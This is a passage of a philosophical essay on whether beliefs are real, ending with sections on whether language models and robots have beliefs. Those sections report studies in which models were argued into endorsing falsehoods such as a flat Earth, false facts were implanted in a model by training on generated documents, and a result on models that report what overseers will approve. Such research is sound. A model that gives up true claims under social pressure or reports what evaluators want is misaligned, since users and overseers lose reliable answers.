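A realist will ask why the metaphor works so well. We can call Italy a boot because it is shaped like one, so perhaps we can speak of inner notes because Ana's brain contains something like a note. A fictionalist can answer that Ana need only behave as if she had such a note. But this brings him close to Ryle and Schwitzgebel, who could agree with him about everything Ana does and would do. They think that "Ana believes that it will rain" literally describes that pattern, while the fictionalist thinks that it literally describes an inner object and that we use it to convey the pattern. Their disagreement is about what the sentence means, and it could continue even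 if they knew everything about Ana.

### Can a fictionalist pretend?

Pretending that something is so is an attitude, and so is going along with a story without believing it. Someone who treats all attitudes as fictional therefore seems unable to state her own view. Wallace raises this problem for versions of fictionalism that, like Bas van Fraassen's account of science, rely on a distinction between accepting a theory and believing it. Posłajko raises it too. According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski in Studia Semiotyczne, he thinks fictionalism faces much the same charge of self-refutation as eliminativism, because we seem to need different attitudes to distinguish talk about the world from talk about a fiction.

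The simplest reply is to choose a version that does not mention attitudes. On one reading that Wallace describes, "according to folk psychology" means that something follows logically from folk psychology, and whether it follows does not depend on what anyone accepts or pretends. This explains what makes the prefaced sentence true, but Moe leaves the preface out, so we still need to know what he is doing when he speaks.

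A defender of pretence can say that pretending consists in a pattern of conduct. For example, Ana's brother talks about what is in her mind but would never ask a surgeon to look for it there. This account of pretending is reasonable, but if pretending can consist in what someone does and would do, it is hard to see why believing cannot. "Ana believes that it will rain" would then be literally true rather than a fiction.

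### Cheap existence

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko allows ascriptions to be true without any preface. He follows Amie Thomasson, who thinks questions about existence are easy to answer. To find out whether there are boulders, we work out when the word "boulder" applies and then look for something that fits. We apply "believes that it will rain" on the basis of what people say and do. What Ana says and does fits, so she believes that it will rain, and so there is at least one belief.

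For Posłajko the hard question is whether beliefs are real, and he answers it with a distinction from a paper that Lewis published in 1983. On Lewis's view there is a property for every collection of things, actual or possible, however arbitrary. Being either an umbrella or a tax lawyer is a property. Ana's umbrella and Rudolfo the alien both have it, but we learn nothing more about either from knowing that they share it. Negative charge is different, because everything that has it is alike in a way that helps to explain what it does. Lewis called properties like charge "natural", and he allowed that properties can be more or less natural. Posłajko counts a property as real if it is reasonably natural, which he judges by three tests:

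1. The things that have it are objectively alike.
2. It figures in causal explanations.
3. We can explain it by its relation to more basic properties, even if we cannot define it in terms of them.

Richard Boyd takes natural kinds to be homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of traits that some mechanism keeps together. The skywatchers' traits formed such a cluster because the villagers' expectations kept them together. Members of a kind don't have to share a hidden essence. A tiger without stripes is still a tiger, but inheritance and natural selection keep most of the traits of tigers together, so we can study some tigers and draw conclusions about others. Philosophers call a category "projectible" if it supports such conclusions. Muhammad Ali Khalidi doesn't require a mechanism, only that a kind be projectible and that its projectibility rest on causal connections.

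Posłajko argues that beliefs do badly even by Khalidi's standard. Psychologists do not agree on how to detect a belief, and they use the notion for so many purposes that it may cover several different mechanisms. Posłajko also objects to treating beliefs as causes. As Zawidzki summarises the objection in Studia Semiotyczne, the state that produces an action seems to be neutral between several beliefs with different contents. The state that moved Ana's arm, for example, might equally well count as the belief that it would rain or the belief that the walk to the bus would be wet. Finally, Posłajko thinks that attempts to explain content in terms of information or biological function have all run into serious trouble.

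### An error he may not need

Posłajko also claims that our present concept of belief is mistaken, because we infer a definite inner cause from someone's conduct. Mölder, in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*, agrees with most of the book but argues that it does not need this claim. What beliefs are like is one question, and what folk psychology implies about them is another, so there are four possible combinations:

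| | Ascriptions imply a definite inner cause | Ascriptions imply very little |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is a natural property | Folk psychology is right about belief | Folk psychology misses most of what belief is |
| Belief is not a natural property | Folk psychology is wrong: Posłajko on our present concept | Folk psychology is right: Posłajko on his revised concept |

Posłajko makes realism about belief depend on whether our concept of belief matches reality. Mölder points out that by this standard Posłajko is a kind of eliminativist now and will become a realist if people take his advice, although nothing about Ana will have changed. This is a good objection to how Posłajko labels his view, but not to his claims about belief. Posłajko replied that he wanted to preserve Churchland's idea that we get something important wrong about our own minds. He thinks the error is only partial, since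 we are right to ascribe the belief to Ana and wrong only in what we then infer.

Mölder also asks why anyone who had stopped treating beliefs as causes would still ascribe them. Posłajko suggests that we could ask which reasons justify an action instead of why it happened. But people would still want to know why it happened, for example which of Ana's two reasons made her take the umbrella.

### Alicja's bet

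In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry argues that socially constructed beliefs pass Posłajko's own tests. In his example, Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Jan and Lena may have nothing relevant in common inside their heads, but both act, think and feel in ways that fit Alicja's model of someone who thinks this. Curry counts this as an objective similarity.

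Jan and Lena's belief also figures in causal explanations. On Saturday, Alicja goes to their bookmaker and bets on whether the two will independently back the same team on Sunday, and she succeeds because she is right about their belief. Psychologists can also investigate more basic properties by studying how Jan and Lena came to have their dispositions and how Alicja came to represent those dispositions as a belief about Poland. Curry admits that this only postpones the problem of content, since Alicja's representation must get its own content from somewhere.

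Posłajko had tried in his book to block this kind of argument. He wrote that to show that a social category is a natural kind, we must find important properties that the people in the category share, not just something that the people who apply the category have in common. He compared belief with race, because there may be a good explanation of how people come to sort one another into races even if the people they sort share nothing important.

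Curry replies that beliefs meet this demand, unlike witchcraft. Witch-hunters could burn a woman whether or not she was a witch, so we can explain what happened to her by studying the witch-hunters alone. But Alicja can expect to win her bet only if she is right about Jan and Lena, so the explanation must include something about them. Curry adds that believers may be alike in their relations to other people. Poisons differ chemically and share only the harm they do to organisms, yet nobody sensibly doubts that poison is real. He also notes that the book lacks a separate argument against socially constructed beliefs, because when Posłajko denies that believers share important properties, he refers back to a chapter about inner cognitive states.

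### Heads of state and a cold sea

In his closing reply in Studia Semiotyczne, Posłajko objects that a category can apply truly to people without being projectible. Many people are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to keep track of them. But some are near-dictators and others perform ceremonies, and there seem to be no surprising generalisations about them all. Posłajko thinks that being a believer is a similarly thin status. He borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright: someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because she likes cold water. Posłajko suspects that people with this belief share little except a readiness to say that the sea is cold, or to nod when someone else does.

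Posłajko is right that truth does not guarantee projectibility, but the example of the cold sea is weak evidence that belief is a thin status. It only repeats the objection Chisholm and Geach made to behavioural definitions. A property that tells us little alone can be informative in combination with others. If we know that a bather hates cold water, knowing whether she believes the sea is cold helps a great deal in predicting what she will do. Money is also uninformative alone, since we cannot predict what someone will buy if we know only that she has twenty euros, yet Posłajko is willing to count money as more real than belief.

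Posłajko also suggests that we predict one another mainly by processes that do not involve ascribing beliefs, so that the ascriptions add little to our predictions. We could test this with a bookmaker's clerk who has never met Jan or Lena. If we told him only that they think Poland will qualify, we would expect him to predict their bets better than he would predict a stranger's.

This result would show that particular beliefs are useful guides to what particular people will do. Posłajko wants surprising generalisations about belief as such, and the evidence for those is weaker. One candidate was the claim that people automatically believe whatever they take in, but later experiments cast doubt on it.

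### Mechanisms outside the head

In Studia Semiotyczne, Zawidzki objects that Posłajko looked for the mechanism behind belief only in the brain, although Boyd's account allows other kinds of mechanism. Zawidzki offers two. From Dennett he takes natural selection, which tends to produce animals that we can predict by treating them as believers. From Brandom he takes the social practice of holding people to their commitments. We can predict that someone who says Cleveland is north of Columbus will also agree that Columbus is south of Cleveland, because other people have shaped her to respect the connection.

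Natural selection seems too general for this purpose. It might explain why there are predictable animals, but it also produces wings and teeth, and it does not explain what people who expect rain have in common. The social mechanism is more specific, but Zawidzki himself stresses how much contrary behaviour it allows. If a man says that a team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can demand an explanation and still say he believes it will lose, whereas someone who thinks she has COVID has to drop the idea when her test comes back negative.

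Posłajko doubts that a role that allows so much could also be a rich basis for prediction. Zawidzki could answer that such cases stay rare because we demand an explanation when they occur. This claim about how well people correct one another could turn out to be false.

### Choleric people and argon

Witold Hensel, another contributor to Studia Semiotyczne, doubts that we can settle whether beliefs are real by asking whether they form a natural kind. He complains that realists who take "belief" to name a natural kind can give up almost any claim about beliefs and remain realists. Some have already given up the claims that beliefs are like sentences and that a person's beliefs are largely consistent. If they keep giving up claims, even Churchland will count as a realist about belief, because he thinks that the brain represents the world. Hensel would rather return to Churchland's original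 question of whether the laws of folk psychology are approximately true.

He also thinks that Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts are too weak to show that anything is real. Stricter accounts required sharp boundaries and a single correct classification, so few scientific categories would qualify. Biologists, for example, use more than twenty concepts of species. Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts admit such categories because they support successful inferences, but merely conventional categories can support successful inferences too. Posłajko had given choleric personality as an example of an arbitrary kind. Hensel points out that it belonged to a theory that dominated medicine from roughly the second century to the seventeenth, and that people drew many useful predictions from it. Choleric personality might even support more inferences than argon does, because argon hardly reacts with anything.

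Posłajko answers that we should remember why we asked about beliefs. Philosophers want to know whether any states both have propositional content and cause behaviour. If there are none, a realist who finds something else to call "belief" has changed the subject. This answers Hensel's first complaint, but it makes the result depend on what interests us, and Curry is interested in the beliefs that people ascribe in everyday life. Hensel's second complaint remains, because if choleric personality can pass the test, passing it is not enough to make something real. Hensel allows that failing the test would still count against the reality of belief.

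### Boulders and beliefs

On Mölder's "ascription theory", belief need not be a natural kind. A person has exactly those mental states that can be canonically ascribed to them. An ascription is canonical if it fits coherently with the person's behaviour, circumstances, background and other mental states, and would not need revising if someone made it. An interpreter who had heard only Ana's remark to her brother might say that she expects sunshine. He would have to revise this once he learned about the forecast, the umbrella and her fondness for teasing, so his ascription is not canonical. Ana can have a belief even if nobody makes the canonical ascription, so everyone could be wrong about her.

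Posłajko asks what interpretation adds here, comparing beliefs with boulders. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across. The boundary is a convention, but nobody thinks that whether a rock is a boulder depends on interpretation. Mölder replies that once we fix the boundary we need only measure the rock, whereas even after we fix the criteria for believing something, we must work out how the evidence fits together in each new case. Posłajko suspects that this only makes beliefs harder to identify than boulders. His suspicion seems justified. A doctor may also need judgement that nobody can reduce to rules to diagnose a disease, and we do not conclude that the disease consists in being diagnosable.

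### What the word "real" decides

Suppose Posłajko, Curry and Mölder watched Ana for a year and had a complete account of her brain. They could all agree that she believed it would rain, that her brother could interpret her correctly, and that no separate item in her head was the belief. Curry would call the belief real because of its place in the lives of people who ascribe it, while Posłajko would still require believers to have more in common before calling it real. Insofar as the two differ only over whether relations to other people count, they are like Reichenbach's merchant and electrician, who did not disagree about any fact. Posłajko says that his definition of realism is not the only possible one, and that beliefs lie somewhere between arbitrary collections and money.

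Their disagreement about projectibility is different, because evidence could show that one of them is wrong. Posłajko thinks we should provisionally deny that beliefs are real until someone finds surprising generalisations about them, whereas Curry sees no reason to favour denial. If nobody has yet looked hard enough, the lack of evidence supports suspending judgement as much as it supports denial.

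Whether belief is a projectible kind would matter to psychologists whatever they called it. In the nicotine experiment, what smokers took to be true about their cigarettes changed how they learned from rewards. If belief is a projectible kind, we might find similar effects when we vary what people believe about the weather or a football team. But if beliefs have as little in common as heads of state do, we should not expect the result to carry over, and researchers would have to study each sort of belief separately.

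## Do language models and robots have beliefs?

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word of a text is, adds one of the likelier words, and repeats. Its developers first adjust the weights of a large neural network until it predicts existing text well, then adjust them again so that people rate its answers highly.

Suppose Ana pastes Tuesday's forecast into a chatbot, which is a language model set up for conversation, and asks whether she will need an umbrella. It answers, "Yes, it will rain." Ana then says that the chatbot thinks it will rain. On some accounts of belief, whether she is right about the chatbot depends on what it would write in other conversations. On others, it depends on what happens inside the model or on how people treat the chatbot.

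### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism counts feelings such as surprise as part of believing, so a machine without experiences could at best be an in-between case of belief, however well it talked. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and most of the public think no machine is yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break, perhaps soon. He thinks researchers will then be unable to settle whether machines are conscious, because every test for consciousness rests on assumptions that some of them reject.

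People will still need to tell one another what machines are likely to do. Schwitzgebel therefore proposes a concept that leaves experience out, which he writes "belief*". Roughly, a language model believes* a proposition P if it meets five conditions:

1. It consistently answers that P when someone asks about P directly.
2. It often outputs P, or something to the same effect, when P is relevant to what it is writing.
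3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Ana can test her chatbot by asking about other things. If it advises her to bring in the washing and, when her brother borrows her screen, tells him to book an indoor court, it does well on the second and fourth conditions. But a standard language model starts every conversation in the same state. If Ana opens a new conversation and leaves out the forecast, the chatbot will no longer say that it will rain. Its belief* about Wednesday lasts only for the conversation in which she gave it the forecast, whereas its belief* that Paris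 is the capital of France is present in every conversation.

Schwitzgebel gives two examples of failure from March 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs, sometimes did the reverse, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Claude answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to ascribe beliefs* to these models on such matters, though he found models very stable on common knowledge. These slips are weak evidence about later models, but they illustrate how a machine could fall short of belief*.

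He thinks talk of beliefs will be hardest to avoid with robots. Suppose a robot that assists nurses enters a patient's room when it is time for the patient's pills. If it goes straight to the second drawer, we will say it knows where the pills are, and if it has to search, we will say it doesn't. Now suppose somebody moved the pills while the robot was away. It goes to the old drawer, asks whether anyone has moved them, and starts looking instead of carrying on as if it had them. The easiest way to explain this is to say that it thought the pills were where it had left them.

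Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, until asking whether robots "really" believe seems like a quibble. This is a prediction about how people will use the word "belief". "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and its meaning changed without anyone making a discovery about machines. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and says that as we use "belief" now, his robot is at best an in-between believer. For some purposes the choice of word may not matter much. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, ask whether a program that predicts reoffending can wrong a person by what it believes about her. They suspect they would lose little by saying "belief-like states" instead.

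### Talking a model out of the round Earth

Researchers have tested the fifth condition, stability, the hardest. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims that nearly everyone accepts, including that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

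Each conversation began with a falsehood, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure, in varying order. They appealed to friendship, raised sceptical doubts about whether the model could know anything, exploited whatever it had conceded, and argued about the argument itself. They gave it no evidence about Spain. They stopped when the model endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

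Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner soon accepted that Barcelona is the capital, after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o eventually wrote that the Earth is flat, after the researchers pointed out that they could not personally verify what scientific authorities say. GPT-4o said only that it was reasonable to accept that the Moon landings were fake. Some newer models held out longer and resisted moves that had worked on the older ones, but the researchers still found conversations in which models gave up claims of this kind.

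Friendship is not evidence about Spain, so in these conversations the models violated the fifth condition. However, we excused Ana for telling her brother to expect sunshine, because she would stop as soon as he left. Similarly, a model that has conceded that the Earth is flat will normally tell the next user who asks that it is round. Whether to excuse the lapse depends on how often it happens in ordinary use, which the researchers did not measure, since they were looking for any conversation that would make a model give up the claim. They also did not compare these claims with less central ones, which the models might have given up even sooner. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the results count against treating these five claims as core beliefs, the kind that a person keeps even when she cannot answer an objection.

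### Looking for a belief inside

If beliefs are theoretical entities, a machine has them only if something inside it functions as a belief. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict the next item in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this confuses a system's purpose with how it achieves that purpose. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced animals that keep track of the truth about some things. A network that is good at predicting text may likewise have come to represent what is true because that helps it predict.

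With people, we can often measure belief by paying for accuracy. Suppose Ana announces a probability *x* of rain, and we pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² euros if it rains and 1 − *x*² if it does not. If she thinks the probability is 0.7, her expected payment from announcing 0.7 is:

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79

If she announces 0.5 she expects to earn 0.75, and if she announces 1 she expects to earn 0.70, so she does best by telling us what she believes. This works only because she wants the money. We have no way to pay a language model, and no reason to think it would want the money. Behavioural definitions of belief failed because of the same missing desire.

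But we can inspect a language model far more closely than a brain. As the model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate program that receives some of these numbers but not the sentence itself. Researchers train it on activations from sentences they know to be true or false, then test whether it can classify new sentences.

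Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes of this kind in 2023 that were right more than 80% of the time on some sets of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. One way this could happen is that the probe had picked up whether the words usually go together:

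| Sentence | Do the words usually go together? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | Yes | No |
| Penguins cannot fly | No | Yes |

A probe that detected only the property in the second column would be right about the first two sentences and wrong about the other two. Many other properties coincide with truth on a convenient list of sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

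Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, most of the sentences the representation marks as true are true. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, and the reason for it is similar. If a model's beliefs were mostly false, they could not explain why it performs so well.

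*Coherence* means that the verdicts fit together. If the network marks "it will rain" as very probable, it should mark "it will not rain" as improbable, and rewording a sentence should not change the verdict. We can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence is too weak a criterion by itself, because the verdicts of a consistent liar or novelist would also fit together.

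*Uniformity* means that the network represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this in 2023, when the activations that marked truth differed between positive and negative sentences about cities. Uniformity is an odd condition on belief, because a creature could keep its beliefs about cities and numbers in different forms. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it because without it we could not identify a network's beliefs on subjects where we do not already know the answer.

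*Use* means that the representation affects what the model does in the way a belief should. Their example is a choice Ana could face. We tell a model that it is raining, that it is leaving the house and does not want to get wet, and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It chooses the umbrella. We then alter its activations so that they mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false instead of true. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was using that representation to decide.

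Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and when the researchers altered activations in the direction the probes had found, the models' behavior reliably changed. Probes trained on varied material worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which matters because earlier probes had failed on negated sentences.

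### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also investigate belief in a machine by trying to give it one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which a false claim was true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each of 24 such claims, a language model generated documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a persuasive prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and a technique for editing individual facts in the network directly.

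They first checked whether the model would apply the claim in tasks that did not mention it. The trained and prompted models both assumed the higher temperature when asked to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, while direct editing mostly failed. They then told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the claim, and some tried to persuade the opposing model, but the prompted models often gave it up.

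*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same depth without separate training for each claim. The researchers trained a model on documents that treated the facts listed in its prompt as true, with 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the claims when someone argued with it over several turns.

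Training did not succeed with every claim. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated this law, it identified the law as the mistake. The model is much like Juliet, whose grading doesn't match what she argues. Schwitzgebel could call the model an in-between case, and Mandelbaum could say that it has stored both laws.

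The researchers also used probes, the first of which they trained on 200 general-knowledge questions and then applied to the implanted claims. It classified most of these claims as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. But it did so for the prompted models as well as the trained ones, even though the prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure. Apparently this sort of probe can detect what a model is assuming for the current conversation, which is less than belief, as when people accept a premise for the sake of argument.

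A second test was harder to pass. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects to separate the false from the true, including the implanted ones, and tested them on the one left out. The results for the claims they had implanted by training depended on how plausible the claim was:

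| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Events before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Two out of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
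| Blatant errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. Their generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference. Similarly, Ana might remember that she heard one fact on the radio and read another in a book, and believe both.

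### What a probe's success shows

A state can carry information without being a belief, as tree rings do about past rainfall. A probe that correctly classifies sentences as true or false shows that the network's activations carry information about which are true. If altering those activations changes the model's choices accordingly, the network also uses that information. This is most of what Lewis requires for belief, because he asked only for a state with the right causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Fodor also requires inner words that the thinker combines, and a network could mark whole sentences as true or false without having them.

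Activations also last only while the network is running. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that such patterns could be at most passing thoughts, and the same is true of what a probe reads. Whatever training changed in the weights is a better candidate for a standing belief, because the weights stay the same when nobody is using the model, just as Ana's belief persists while she sleeps. Slocum and colleagues could add a claim about cakes by training, but this does not show whether any separate part of the weights is the belief about cakes.

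The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal for interpretability researchers. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of a machine's algorithms, and perhaps of its surroundings, and list its propositional attitudes as they change. Further versions would record the machine's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude. The log for Ana's chatbot might include "believes that it will rain" and "believes that Ana wants to stay dry". It is less clear whether the log should also include "believes that Wednesday will not be dry". We had the same difficulty in counting Ana's own beliefs about the rain. A probe cannot determine which entries are worth making, so someone has to decide.

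Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match directions or circuits in a network with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. The probes that failed on negated sentences are evidence of this fragility. However, applying Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use also requires looking at behaviour, so the two sides disagree mainly about where to begin.

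Behaviour also has limits as a guide to belief. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a program that answers questions about the weather. Its developers reward the answers they judge to be true, and their judgements during training are assumed to be always correct. An honest program, which reports what its own model of the weather implies, would earn full marks. So would a program that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. The two programs would answer differently only when the developers were wrong, as they might be if they relied on a jammed wind gauge that always showed calm. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest program.

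In Sellars's story, Jones faced the same problem when he trained Dick, because Dick could have earned applause just by learning to say what Jones would applaud.

The theorem implies that the developers cannot be sure from the training record which dispositions they have produced. It does not imply that belief is something deeper than dispositions, because the two programs would give different answers once the gauge jammed, so their dispositions differ. The proof also assumes that the program has beliefs, which it treats as a causal model of the program's surroundings.

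### An agent with a diary

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think language agents are the strongest candidates for having beliefs among existing machines. A language agent is a program that connects a language model to files containing memories, goals and plans. Their main example is the agents that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent stored what it observed as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model rated the importance of these memories, selected the relevant ones, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which the agent could revise as things happened.

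One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that we could hardly explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. So Dennett should count the agent as a believer, and so should anyone who thinks belief consists in dispositions to act and reason. Schwitzgebel would consider it a borderline case unless it was conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence beginning "You desire that".

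In Smallville, typing a sentence into a file may be enough to create a desire, because the program feeds such sentences into every plan. A note on Ana's door saying "you want to stay dry" would not make her want to, because she has other wants and can ignore it. Together, Smallville's memory stream and program are very nearly the screen of sentences and the scanning device that Stich imagined.

A more serious difficulty is that much of what guides the agent is not in the file. No entry needs to say that parties have guests or that guests like food, because the language model has already learned this. The agent would therefore have two kinds of belief, which might conflict. The memories reach the model as text in a prompt, and Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon prompted claims when challenged. But they tested claims that contradicted what the model had already learned. Nothing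 in the weights contradicts the news that a neighbour is coming to the party, so this difficulty counts mainly against ascribing surprising beliefs to agents based on their files.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for internal representations and dispositions to act in language models like ChatGPT. They argue that these models satisfy important conditions from several theories of representation. Dispositions to act are harder to find in a chatbot that only produces text. Ana's chatbot, for example, can tell her to take an umbrella but can't take one itself. This is less of a problem for a language agent that can place orders or control a robot.

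### Holding a chatbot to its word

On Brandom's score-keeping account, to believe something is to have a commitment that others can ask the believer to defend. A chatbot can behave as if it had such a commitment. If Ana's brother asks the chatbot how it knows that rain is coming, it can cite the forecast. If he points out that the forecast was last week's, it can withdraw the claim.

But he can't do much with this score once the conversation is over. If he opens a new one on Thursday to complain that he got soaked, a chatbot without access to the earlier conversation has no record of its advice. And if a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund, the customer will expect the shop to pay. The commitment seems to belong to the shop, as it would if the promise were on a sign in the window. A language agent with a memory stream is a better candidate for having commitments of its own, because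 it could record what it had promised and plan around it.

In some of the conversations where models gave up the claim that the Earth is round, the model was first led to concede that it had no real knowledge and was then held to that concession. The models responded to being held to what they had said, but they were bad at deciding which of two conflicting commitments to give up. A person would usually take back the remark about knowledge before denying that 2 + 2 = 4.

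On Kusch's stronger view, being a believer is a status a community confers, so we could make the nursing robot a believer by collectively treating it as one. Schwitzgebel predicts the same change in how people talk, but on his view it would give the word "belief" a new meaning and leave the robot unchanged. If we think a society could wrongly treat its robots as believers, or wrongly refuse to, we cannot accept Kusch's view of them.

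### Actors and characters

Developers train a chatbot to continue conversations as a helpful assistant would. If Ana asks it to talk like a ship's captain of 1850, it will produce the captain's opinions about the weather instead. This suggests treating the assistant as a character too. "The chatbot thinks that it will rain" would then describe a character, as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" does.

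Fictionalism is easier to defend for chatbots than for people. A conversation with a chatbot is a text we can read to find out what the assistant in it believes, whereas folk psychology has no authorised text. Fictionalism about chatbots also avoids the charge of self-refutation, since Ana can pretend that a chatbot has beliefs while having beliefs of her own.

It is less clear whether there is anything behind the character. An actor playing Macbeth says that he sees a dagger, but believes that he is on a stage. If a language model played roles in this sense, it would need beliefs of its own as well as the character's. ChatGPT 4.5's changing opinions about waffles suggest that it had no settled view. But when Slocum and colleagues told models to answer according to what they actually believed, the models often dropped claims that came from a prompt and kept most claims that came from training.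 So what a model writes because of its instructions can differ from what it writes when told to set them aside. A fictionalist can reply that "a model saying what it really believes" is just another character. That may be so, but we learn less from calling a claim fiction when more characters share it and act on it.

According to Toon, we speak of Ana as if she had a note inside her. The Smallville agent does have notes inside it, written in English, and consults them before it acts. If Toon is right about what belief talk literally means, then, strangely, such talk could be literally true of the agent but only metaphorical when applied to Ana. He might answer that this is one more reason not to take the metaphor literally.

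People who study how humans interact with robots often say that someone can ascribe a belief to a robot without supposing that the robot really has it. In a famous early experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people described even moving triangles and circles as having beliefs and desires. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that ascription and commitment come apart so easily. He argues that to ascribe a mental state is already to believe something about the robot, and that researchers should find out what. A nurse who says "it thinks the pills are in the drawer" might mean any of these:

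- The robot really has this belief, as a colleague might (realism).
- Something non-mental, such as an entry in its database, makes the sentence true (reductionism).
- The robot has this belief in a story she is going along with (fictionalism).

A person might have no opinion about whether robots have beliefs, or might think they don't. Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because he thinks it is a decision to predict the robot's behavior by attributing beliefs to it, rather than a belief about its mind.

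Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke point out that there is no evidence that people's views on whether a robot really has a mind affect how they predict its behaviour. Datteri replies that the lack of evidence is a reason to look for some. He also suggests that people will find a robot less like a human if they are realists about human minds and reductionists about the robot's. He offers no new data, but both claims are testable. A researcher could tell some nurses that the robot looks up the drawer in a stored table, tell others nothing, and compare how well each group predicts what the robot does after someone moves the pills.

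### One robot, opposite verdicts

The nursing robot goes to the second drawer, from which somebody has taken the pills. Philosophers who agree about everything it does can still disagree about whether it believes that the pills are there:

| Account | Does it believe this? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's interpretivism | Yes | Whether we predict it well by treating it as a believer |
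| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | In between at best, unless it is conscious | Whether it has experiences such as surprise |
| Lewis's functional roles | Yes, unless someone is steering it by radio | Whether states of the robot itself have the right causes and effects |
| Mandelbaum's stored representations | Yes, if it has stored where the pills are | How its memory works |
| Brandom's score-keeping | No, unless it can answer for what it says | Whether others can hold it to a commitment |

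Engineers could settle the third and fourth rows by examining the robot, but nobody knows how to settle the second. The answers in the first and last rows might still differ even if we knew everything about the robot, because Brandom requires a believer to take part in giving reasons and Dennett does not.

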